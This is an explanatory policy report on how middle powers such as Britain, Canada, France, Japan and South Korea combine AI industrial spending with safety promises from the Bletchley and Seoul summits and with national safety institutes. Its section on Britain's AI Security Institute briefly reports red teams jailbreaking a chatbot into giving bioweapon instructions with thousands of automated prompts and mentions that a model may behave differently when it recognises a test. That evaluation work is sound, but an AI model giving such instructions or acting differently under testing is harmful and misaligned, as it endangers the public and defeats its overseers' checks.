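# How middle powers combine AI promotion with AI safety commitments

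## Which states are AI middle powers, and what they have promised

AI middle powers are states that are influential in the world economy, or in their own region, but have no company that builds the most capable AI models. Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are the usual examples. Their firms and public services buy AI and their governments write rules for it, but the best models come from a few companies in the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that each of these states has to govern the products of foreign companies that it "cannot license or tax".

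Much of the gap is due to money. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), private investment in AI in the United States was nearly $286 billion in 2025, and capital spending by five American technology companies looked set to pass $700 billion in 2026. No group of middle powers can match that. Middle powers also depend on the United States politically. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its strongest models. It later lifted the order, but Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, sees the episode as a reminder that much of the world has access to frontier AI only as long as Washington allows it.

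The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training takes compute (chips, data centres and electricity), and engineers measure the amount used by counting arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and many others are far less capable.

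### Two definitions

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, uses the term narrowly in *A roadmap for AI middle powers* to mean "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". His examples include Germany, France, Japan and South Korea, but also India, whose income per person is far lower, so the definition is looser than its wording suggests.

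Leicht focuses on what such a country can contribute to an economy full of AI, and what it can trade for access to the best systems. He thinks almost all of these countries are too far behind in energy, compute and skilled people to build leading models, and advises them not to try. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend that they compete instead on how well they adapt frontier AI to government and business. Leicht told Reed (2026) in a June interview that without a plan of this kind, most countries outside the United States and China face all of the risk and almost none of the benefit.

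Schwab and colleagues kept Leicht's term but changed the criterion, because a test of economic advancement leaves out countries whose rule-making matters for other reasons. These include Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions in the study, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Schwab and colleagues instead define a middle power by its place in the AI economy, as one that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate the creation of models, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy them. To apply this definition, they use outside estimates of training compute to check whether any developer headquartered in the country had trained a model at or above the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's frontier AI law by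 30 July 2026. Their sample of nineteen states and the European Union is very uneven, with composite scores of national weight ranging from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France.

Canada, France, Japan and South Korea are currently middle powers under both definitions. If one of them produced a frontier developer, it would remain a middle power under Leicht's definition but not under that of Schwab and colleagues, because its government would then have authority over a developer before a model existed. Schwab and colleagues' definition is therefore better for questions about safety, which depend heavily on who has that authority.

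### Mistral, Cohere and Google DeepMind

Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models. Published estimates put both companies' models below 10²⁶ operations, so Schwab and colleagues keep France and Canada in their sample as boundary cases. However, both companies signed a set of safety commitments in 2024 that applied only to frontier models, and Chatham House notes that Mistral promotes itself as a frontier AI company.

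A fixed number of operations is also an awkward way to separate middle powers from the leaders, because the leaders use more compute with each generation. Mistral could cross the threshold while falling further behind them, and France would then stop counting as a middle power despite being no less dependent. According to Brookings, Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. France can regulate and subsidise a national developer, but that gives it no say over the models that most worry safety researchers. South Korea is in a similar position. Its science ministry counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China, and Brookings judges that Korean models are not yet as good as the best.

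The United Kingdom is hard to classify. Google DeepMind is a frontier developer with its headquarters in London, but Google, an American company, has owned it since 2014. If a developer's location is what matters, the UK hosts a frontier developer and is not a middle power. Schwab and colleagues still include it, which makes sense only if they count the American parent as the developer.

There is a good argument for looking at who owns DeepMind, because its American parent controls the budget and the data centres and is subject to American law abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store in other countries. But British inspectors, courts and tax collectors can reach DeepMind's offices and many of its researchers, so "cannot license or tax" overstates British weakness. The UK is best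 regarded as a middle power with a foothold that the others lack.

A middle power's parliament can pass laws that apply to foreign companies. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government tabled a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But a middle power has no assurance that a company in California would comply rather than withdraw its product.

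### The safety promises of Bletchley and Seoul

The safety promises date mainly from two summits. The UK hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by misuse or by accident, and placed a particularly strong responsibility on the developers. They made weaker commitments themselves, resolving to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies in proportion to them and support an international research network. They also said they would "identify, understand and as appropriate act". In the same paragraph they recognised the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, so the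 economic aim was in the text from the start.

A smaller group went further on testing. Ten countries and the EU, this time without China, met ten companies, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. This role covered only models "developed within their countries", so it meant little for most of the governments present, which had no frontier developers. They got only a plan to share results with countries where a model would be used, when sharing was safe and appropriate, and a reminder that each government remains responsible for protecting its own citizens.

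The UK used the summit to launch a safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The institute's goal was to be ready to assess the next generation of models, some of which would come out in 2024.

South Korea and the UK ran the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three government texts, all in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU backed creating or expanding safety institutes and connecting them in a network. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU warned specifically of models that could help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deception or by copying themselves. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds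 at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China took part in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but is not among the signatories.

The ministers repeated the Bletchley restriction and spoke of evaluating models "developed in our jurisdictions", though they also accepted a broader role in setting rules for models available in their markets. In the section on innovation, which follows the one on safety, they promised to support AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance, and to give small firms and universities easier access to AI resources.

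Sixteen companies made their own promises at Seoul by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American, one was Chinese and six were from middle powers, among them Mistral, Cohere and South Korea's Naver and Samsung. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, how the company would keep risks below them and what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

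That is the strongest sentence in any of the summit texts, but the companies decide what it means. Each sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Each may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why. Governments act as advisers, with a special place for "home governments", meaning those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the US government. For DeepMind, it depends on who signed. AGORA's copy lists only Google, while the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists "Google / Google DeepMind" as a single entry. If the signatory is Google, the British government is not DeepMind's home government, even though DeepMind is based in London.

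None of these promises was legally binding. The governments created no body to monitor one another's compliance and no penalty for failing to act. The companies described their commitments as voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' commitments in the British press release but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

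There was already some evidence for his caution. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the British institute that access. Six months is not long for arrangements of this kind, and the delay did not mean the developers had refused, but the institute had no legal means of making them move faster. Domestic law has only partly addressed this since then. Of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, 22 percent are binding.

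### What the same governments promised at home

Labour's manifesto for Britain's 2024 election, quoted in The Stack's *Local council crimping your AI strategy Labour has a plan*, covered both AI promotion and AI safety. It promised an industrial strategy to support the AI sector, an end to planning barriers for data centres and a National Data Library to help research and public services. It also promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That pledge went beyond anything governments had agreed at Bletchley or Seoul, and voters could hold Labour to it.

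Elsewhere, governments often present the economic offer as sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a state controls or can at least rely on without another government's consent. The term's meaning varies widely across the national strategies surveyed by Chatham House. South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of the system depends on a foreign company or government. Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy is narrower, with public supercomputers and a fund to help users pay for computing time. The British plan includes three tiers of compute, the third of which is capacity abroad that belongs to foreign partners. Chatham House even treats full alignment with the United States or China as a route to sovereign AI for many middle powers, a use of the term that comes close to including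 dependence on favorable terms.

Japan wants AI to raise productivity as its workforce shrinks. France wants to be an AI "powerhouse" and to lead research in a few fields with direct social benefits, such as health care. Promises like these come with budgets, building sites and companies that will object if the money stops. A promise to study catastrophic risk with 27 other countries has no comparable constituency. That is a reason to expect it to give way when the two kinds of promise compete for money or a minister's attention, though it does not prove that this has happened.

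The British manifesto shows the strain most clearly. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported in October that, two years after the election, the government was still presenting itself as a leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems (UK government, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common standards through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing a dedicated law at home. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, then justified this to the BBC by saying that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin,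 *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

Reynolds's argument raises two questions for every middle power. The first is whether pursuing growth weakens safety capacity, meaning the money, staff, access to models and legal powers that let a state find AI risks and act on them. The second is how much leverage these states have, meaning how much a developer or foreign government would lose by refusing them. If Reynolds is right, fear of losing access has already stopped Britain from passing one law, and the developers and the US government have leverage over Britain. If the companies need the British market or the help of British testers more than he supposes, his government could have kept its promise and lost less than it feared.

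## How governments pay for computing power and national AI companies

Middle powers' economic promises mostly concern computing power and domestic AI companies. The sums, though large for a research budget, are small for this industry. Reuters put the British government's June 2026 hardware programme at £1.1 billion ($1.47 billion). At the pace Brookings expects for 2026, five American technology companies together spend that much on capital projects in less than a day.

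Governments try to get private investors to cover most of the cost. Besides building public computing facilities, they buy shares in companies, promise to buy products that do not exist yet, make it easier to build private data centres and invite foreign companies to build them. These methods differ in who pays, who owns the result and who may use it, so they also differ in how much they reduce a country's dependence on American chips, cloud services and models.

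### Public supercomputers and subsidised computing time

The state buys a public supercomputer, a university or public laboratory usually runs it, and researchers and small companies apply for time on it. Britain groups its machines, including Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, into a service called the AI Research Resource. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) adds a £750 million machine, which Reuters expects to start work in 2030. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), or "AI for All", the government promised a supercomputer for researchers and smaller firms by 2031.

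Researchers with time on Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer do not have to rent computing power from an American cloud company, and no foreign government can switch the machine off. But it runs on more than 5,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and Britain can replace them with newer ones only as long as the US government lets Nvidia sell them. Canada is in the same position. Its government admits that factories abroad make almost all of its GPUs.

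South Korea bought chips directly to get capacity sooner. In 2025 its parliament set aside 1.46 trillion won for about 13,000 GPUs. Three domestic companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, agreed to install and run them, mostly for universities, start-ups and national projects. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country with over 260,000 more GPUs, up to 50,000 of them for public projects and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. These purchases reduce South Korea's need for foreign cloud providers but make it more dependent on Nvidia, an American company.

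Japan has relied more on private ownership. In April 2024 its economy ministry offered five domestic companies up to ¥72.5 billion towards AI computing, most of it to the cloud company Sakura Internet. The companies own the machines and sell time on them, so Japan gets domestic suppliers rather than a public service, though these suppliers still buy from Nvidia.

Canada also pays part of its companies' computing bills. Its AI Compute Access Fund opened in March 2025 with C$300 million, and the 2026 strategy added C$700 million. On 26 November 2026, AI minister Evan Solomon announced that the fund would cover up to 80 percent of eligible costs for companies that buy from a "sovereign" provider, and up to 50 percent for those that buy from the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, reports that a sovereign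 provider must be Canadian in its registration, ownership and decision-making, and must store and process data in the country. In the fund's first phase, customers of either kind of provider could get 67 percent, provided the equipment and data stayed in Canada.

Under the new subsidy rates, a customer pays C$200,000 of a C$1 million bill from a sovereign provider but C$500,000 of the same bill from a foreign one. A Canadian-owned cloud could therefore charge up to two and a half times as much as a foreign one for the same work before its customers would save money by switching. Some margin is probably necessary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* expects computing power that Canada owns to be smaller in scale, and probably costlier, than what it could rent from the large American clouds. The subsidy supports independence from foreign owners but not from foreign chips,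 since a Canadian-owned cloud full of Nvidia processors would qualify.

*Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the fund has been slow to commit its money. About twenty months after opening, it had committed just over C$118 million to 89 companies, about 12 percent of its enlarged total. Applications far exceeded the original C$300 million, so low demand does not explain the slow pace. The first call for proposals closed in July 2025, but the government did not name the first 44 recipients until May 2026. The fund is open to companies with fewer than 500 employees that have revenue or have raised a substantial first round of investment, and start-ups of that size may find ten months a long wait for a decision on their computing budget.

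### State shares in AI companies

When a government buys shares, it supplies cash and the company decides what to build. Britain spreads its money across many small companies. Its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund has invested in Ineffable Intelligence and Cosine, which work on models, and in OLIX, a chip designer. According to the UK government, OLIX had already raised $220 million from investors in 2026. The fund also offers computing time and help with visas. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that "AI trust, integrity and assurance" was one of the government's five priority areas for sovereign AI (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so some of this money may reach companies that sell safety tools.

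The state-owned British Business Bank is also investing up to £150 million in a new hardware fund, its largest fund investment so far. Playground Global, an American venture capital firm, will manage the fund and open an office in Britain, its first outside the United States. Britain gains an experienced investor, but the government will not choose which companies to fund.

On 29 October 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the federal government would buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares in one company, Cohere. That is nearly £900 million, more than the whole British fund. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what Cohere promised in return. By 2030, the company will create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there. It will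 also keep its headquarters in the country, invest in Canadian research partnerships and "keep working with" the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

Ottawa will pay in stages and expects regular progress reports, including on jobs and investment. It could easily tell whether Cohere had hired 1,000 people. The safety condition has no number or deadline and requires Cohere to continue something it already does, so Ottawa would struggle to withhold a payment over it. Cohere wanted the money, so Ottawa was in a good position to ask for more, such as testing by the institute before each major release.

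The Cohere deal also shows that public money may be only a small part of a headline figure. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Cohere was seeking C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. The federal government would supply at most C$1.6 billion of that, or 23 percent. Nvidia, the Canadian telephone company Bell, Germany's Schwarz Group and other private investors would have to supply the rest, at least C$5.4 billion. If the valuation includes the new money, the full federal contribution would buy about 4.5 percent of the company. That stake is too small to direct Cohere, so the conditions of the deal matter more than the shares.

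The investment gives Canadian ministries and banks a domestic supplier of models, with more control over where their data goes. The government calls Cohere one of a handful of "frontier model companies" in the world, although Cohere falls below Schwab and colleagues' threshold. Its customers will therefore still want American models for the hardest work. Cohere also needs American suppliers. In December 2024, Ottawa promised Cohere C$240 million for computing time in a new Canadian data centre, and Cohere chose an American company, CoreWeave, to run the centre.

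In France, the public investment bank Bpifrance has a small stake in Mistral. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025 by investing €1.3 billion. This increased European ownership of Mistral but gave the French state little additional control over it.

South Korea supports its model developers mainly with resources. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies can adapt. It offered them GPUs, data and help with hiring, and planned to drop the weakest teams at intervals. The ministry also checks that the models are Korean. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the country's strongest developers, because its entry reused a component from Qwen, a Chinese model made by Alibaba. This test of independence is unusually strict, but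 it applies only to the model, so a team could pass with a system trained entirely on Nvidia chips.

The programme is part of a rapid expansion in government funding for AI. In November 2025, President Lee Jae-myung asked parliament for 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure of 3.3 trillion won. Of the countries compared here, South Korea has gone furthest in trying to have every layer of the AI stack at home.

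### Guaranteed purchases

A new chip company has trouble raising money without customers, and customers do not want to rely on a chip nobody has used. Britain is trying to solve this with an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets an agreed standard. The government has put £150 million into the commitment, up from £100 million, for new chips designed for inference, which means running a trained model. It plans to spend another £250 million on other specialised hardware. All £400 million will go into the £750 million supercomputer, so the state will own the chips and researchers will use them.

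The commitment is small beside private investment in the same companies. Fractile, a British designer of inference chips, raised £165 million in one round in May 2026. The government adds a working public machine in which a company can show bigger buyers that its chip works. It hopes that British firms will eventually win 5 percent of the world market for AI chips, which it values at $50 billion in annual sales. Raconteur points out that the plan does not require the government to buy from British companies, and that several prominent British chip companies have foreign owners. Part of the benefit will therefore probably go abroad.

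If the chips work, Britain will depend less on Nvidia for running models. But it will depend on foreign factories as much as before, because only a few places in the world can make the most advanced chips, as the government says in the plan.

Canada is using the same idea for data centres, which are measured by the power they draw. In its budget of November 2026 the government promised Canadian companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign AI compute through "backstops and offtake agreements". *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026) cites a consultancy's estimate that all the AI data centres now available in Canada total 300 megawatts. Builders need firm orders before banks will lend to them, and small Canadian companies lose out because builders prefer orders from large foreign companies with good credit. "Almost nobody has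 capacity available at any price," said Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab, a start-up.

The details are still unsettled, but the Canadian government seems likely to pool computing orders from many small start-ups and guarantee payment. Private builders would pay for and own the data centres, and the start-ups would rent the capacity. The government would pay only if the start-ups could not, so the guarantee would look almost free in the budget despite the real risk. Sean Mullin, a former adviser to the prime minister who helped design Canada's compute strategy, noted that current building plans assume a huge rise in demand for AI. If demand fell short, taxpayers could have to pay for unused computing time.

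### Planning, power and foreign data centres

The largest figures in national AI strategies are for data centres that private companies will build and own. The state mainly contributes permits and help with land and electricity. Britain does this through AI Growth Zones, where the government promises faster planning decisions and better access to power. By June 2026 the government had counted £28 billion of private investment in these zones, about twenty-five times the value of its hardware plan.

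France has gone furthest in this direction. On the eve of the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced that companies and foreign funds had pledged to invest about €109 billion over several years. This total did not represent French public spending. It is approximate, partly because the United Arab Emirates pledged a range of €30 billion to €50 billion.

The Emirati money is for a campus near Paris. In May 2025 its partners were MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, Nvidia, Mistral and Bpifrance. They planned to start building in the second half of 2026, open the first part in 2028 and eventually reach 1.4 gigawatts. Having Mistral and Bpifrance as partners gives France some influence over the campus and gives a French developer a place to train its models, but the chips are American and much of the capital is Emirati.

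More pledges followed at the 2026 Choose France investment summit. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, puts the AI and data-centre commitments at more than €110 billion, while Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, gives €93 billion for the summit. By either count, most of the money would come from the Japanese company SoftBank, which pledged up to €75 billion for three data centres in northern France. *Choose France* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) describes further data-centre and cloud projects in November.

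A foreign-owned data centre in France pays local taxes and must follow local building and energy rules. Its owner decides who may use it, and an American owner must also obey American law. Governments often call such projects sovereign because of their location, but Canada's new rules are stricter because they take ownership into account. The distinction will matter more as American companies expand. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026) cites a European Commission report forecasting that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will run 65 percent of Europe's data centres by 2028.

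Canada welcomes the same companies. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a data centre in Alberta, more than six times the C$2 billion that Ottawa set aside for its sovereign compute strategy in 2024. *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta were among 23 companies that signed a federal accord in September 2026, promising that their facilities would not raise power prices or waste water. Local residents care about both issues, and the promises did not require the companies to change their models.

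A shortage of electricity holds back many of these projects. The French pledges of 2026 would add about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, as much as six of the country's largest nuclear reactors produce. Officials and investors have warned that a lack of grid capacity and slow permits could delay them, Chang reports. In Britain, large electricity users had asked for 125 gigawatts of new connections by June 2025, up from 41 gigawatts seven months earlier, according to Ofgem, the energy regulator. Many of the projects behind these requests will never be built, since national demand peaks at about 45 gigawatts, but they can still delay others in the queue.

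Canada's grid is clean but has little power to spare for large data centres. The government estimates that Canadian businesses will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. The sovereign data centres it is now negotiating would supply 850 megawatts by then, about 15 percent of that need, and the government expects American cloud companies to build much of the rest.

### How much of the money is public, and how much has been spent

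| Programme | Public money promised | Private money pledged | Spent or committed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Sovereign AI Fund and hardware plan (June 2026) | £1.6bn; supercomputer due in 2030 | £28bn for AI Growth Zones, counted separately | No total given |
| Canada: Compute Access Fund (from March 2025) | C$1bn | None; companies pay the rest of their own bills | Over C$118m committed by 26 November 2026 |
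| Canada: shares in Cohere (October 2026) | Up to C$1.6bn, in stages | About C$5.4bn, if Cohere reaches its target | No payment reported at the announcement |
| France: Paris summit pledges (February 2025) | None identified in the total | About €109bn over several years | No total given |
| South Korea: AI budget for 2026 (proposed November 2025) | 10.1tn won | None in this figure | No total given |

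The last column is nearly empty because governments announce budgets more carefully than they report spending. Only the Canadian computing fund has a clear running total, and even that total covers commitments, which the fund pays out later as companies incur costs.

Governments also announce the same money several times. In Britain, the £1.6 billion that ministers quote for sovereign AI includes the £1.1 billion hardware plan, which includes the £750 million supercomputer. The supercomputer budget includes £400 million for chip purchases, of which £150 million is for new chips. Adding up all five figures would give £4 billion, two and a half times the real amount. Canada's C$1 billion computing fund likewise includes C$300 million from the C$2 billion strategy of 2024. The Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) notes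 that the June document mixes new measures with ones already announced.

### Build, specialise or adopt

Politicians and researchers disagree about whether this is the right way to spend the money. In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko proposed that Britain train its own national model. The Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, would lead the work, and he declared that he advises it. He argued that American models could become unavailable again, as they had that month, and that Britain should not rely on Chinese ones. He said the institute could train a British model on data from bodies such as the BBC and the Met Office "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars".

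That price is plausible for a modest model but far too low for one that could compete with the best. A modest model could keep basic services going if Britain lost access to American ones. But Britain could get much the same protection from Mistral, which publishes some models for anyone to download and run. A British model therefore makes sense only if Britain distrusts its allies as well as the United States and China, or needs something that only British data can provide. South Korea's competition will provide better evidence of what a determined middle power can achieve, since the state is paying several teams to try.

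The minister preferred that Britain specialise. She said that it should control important parts of the supply chain and offer technologies that "no one else can live without", and she named AI hardware as one of the most promising. This suits a country with good chip designers and too little money to do everything. But it is slow, and it fails if customers find a substitute or if foreign investors buy the successful companies. Since 2016, the Japanese company SoftBank has owned Arm, the British chip designer that the government presents as its great success. Specialisation also wouldn't give a hospital or bank a replacement if it lost access to an American model next year. It could only make the United States more reluctant to cut Britain off.

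Others would put adoption first. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a piece by guest contributors to the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Britain and Canada cannot win a contest to build the largest models and do not need to. It says that for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, a model close to the best is good enough if organisations use it well. Leicht and Ball gave similar advice.

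Canadian figures support the argument that wider use of AI would do more for growth than additional computing power. Only 12 percent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized firms the share was about 8 percent, compared with 18 percent in France and 26 percent in Germany. Fewer than a quarter of Canadians had received any training in AI, and one international comparison ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy. A national supercomputer would do little to improve adoption or training, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that money Canada spends on building compute cannot also be spent on adoption.

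Adoption works only as long as someone keeps supplying the models. The more hospitals and factories depend on an American system, the more a country loses if Washington or the developer withdraws it. Middle powers can reduce this risk cheaply by making it easy to switch suppliers and by keeping a weaker model in reserve. Trying to match the leaders would cost far more and would probably fail. Most public money is therefore best spent on adoption with a fallback, and specialisation makes sense where a country already has strong companies. Full national models are hard to justify on economic grounds alone, though defence and intelligence agencies may have other reasons to want them.

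Canada has not chosen between building up its own AI industry and spreading the use of AI. Its government calls its infrastructure approach "build-partner-buy" and wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034. Its two main adoption programmes for smaller firms are worth C$500 million each, and one of them is financing from a state bank. The Cohere investment alone could cost more than both together. Conservatives and independent experts told Global News (*5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*) that the strategy was "very short on details", which makes it difficult to tell which aim the government will put first when money runs short.

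The RUSI contributors see safety as helping adoption, because they expect people to accept AI in hospitals and armed forces only if they trust it. They want Britain and Canada to share the work of testing AI systems. Governments that buy foreign models on a large scale would then need public bodies with enough skill and access to find out what those models can do.

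## How safety institutes are built and what they can do

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied now have a public body that evaluates AI models. The oldest is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was launched under a different name at the Bletchley summit. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, stated in its July 2026 annual report that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had over 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026). No law requires companies to take part, so AISI sees a new model early only if the developer agrees, and it can only advise if it finds something dangerous.

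### From agreement to report

In pre-deployment testing, someone other than the developer tests a model before its release. The process starts with an agreement. AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT, and has signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. These arrangements are voluntary, so each company chooses which models to submit. No British law sets how early a company must hand over a model or how long testers may use it.

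AISI has more access to AI models than ordinary customers do. Developers usually sell their models with filters that block dangerous requests, and AISI can have some of these filters switched off to see what the model itself can do. But its researchers get no information about how companies train their leading models, as The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026. They have to judge a model by its behaviour, which is a handicap because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI is studying this possibility.

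Some of the tests measure what a model can do. In a cyber range, a simulated company network, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools and works through many steps on its own) tries to break in and find protected data. Other tests measure how much a model adds to what its users could already do, because a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. Red teams act as attackers and try to get past a model's safeguards. In one session that The New York Times describes, they sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. They took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

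The testers then tell the company what they found. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said that companies try to fix the problem and report back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. But a serious finding does not normally stop a release, since AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested and most of those models are available to the public.

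AISI publishes some of its results, occasionally very quickly, as when it released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. It shares much of its other research only with certain government agencies and companies. This secrecy is often sensible because a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the companies responded to its findings.

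AISI can warn the developer, ministers and the security agencies about a bad result, but it cannot delay the release or make the company change the model. British law does not define a bad result. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and the great majority name a type of test without giving a threshold or a condition for failure. The Seoul commitments let companies set their own thresholds, so a developer could receive an alarming report from AISI and still conclude that its model was safe enough to sell.

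### Six evaluation bodies compared

The table compares AISI with five other bodies that evaluate models or could. A dash marks a missing figure, though the body may well publish it elsewhere.

| Body | Founded | Parent body | Legal basis | Budget | Technical staff | Models tested before release | Power to act on a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | November 2023 | Science ministry (DSIT) | No statute | £240m for 2026–27 to 2029–30, about £60m a year | Over 100 (July 2026) | Over 30 tested in all; DSIT gives no separate pre-release count | None |
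| Canada: CAISI | November 2024 | Innovation ministry | No statute | C$50m over five years at launch, about C$10m a year | — | — | None |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Framework Act | — | — | — | None |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | Defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | No separate legal status | — | — | — | None |
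| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | — | — | — | None |
| EU: AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | AI Act | — | — | — | Can supervise models on the market and fine developers |

The New York Times put the British government's backing for AISI at £360 million, probably because it counted an extra £120 million from outside the four-year settlement. Even on DSIT's lower figure, AISI gets about eight times as much a year as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Canada's institute launched with a budget that averaged roughly a tenth of AISI's a year. Ottawa promised in its 2026 strategy to expand the institute, which Schwab and colleagues say is now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute.

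The bodies differ in structure as well as size. AISI is a directorate of a ministry, so ministers can change its name or remit without asking Parliament. INESIA coordinates the work of existing French agencies. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that one body in Canada runs academic research, another does government-directed research, and the national research council had recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models.

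Schwab and colleagues found that the EU AI Office is the only evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions that can act on its findings. South Korea's legislation comes closest to the EU's, since both have binding law requiring companies to evaluate their models, but the Korean institute has no enforcement powers of its own.

This finding concerns formal powers. Schwab and colleagues did not check whether each body had the staff, money or skill to use them. The European Commission is still building its ability to test and has committed to fund an evaluation capacity by 2027. EU law also lets developers carry out the required tests themselves. The AI Office may therefore have to rely heavily on evidence from the companies it supervises. AISI can produce its own evidence but has no power to act on it. Schwab and colleagues conclude that bodies outside the EU mainly lack authority rather than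 capability. That is true of Britain but less obviously true of Canada, which has much less money for testing.

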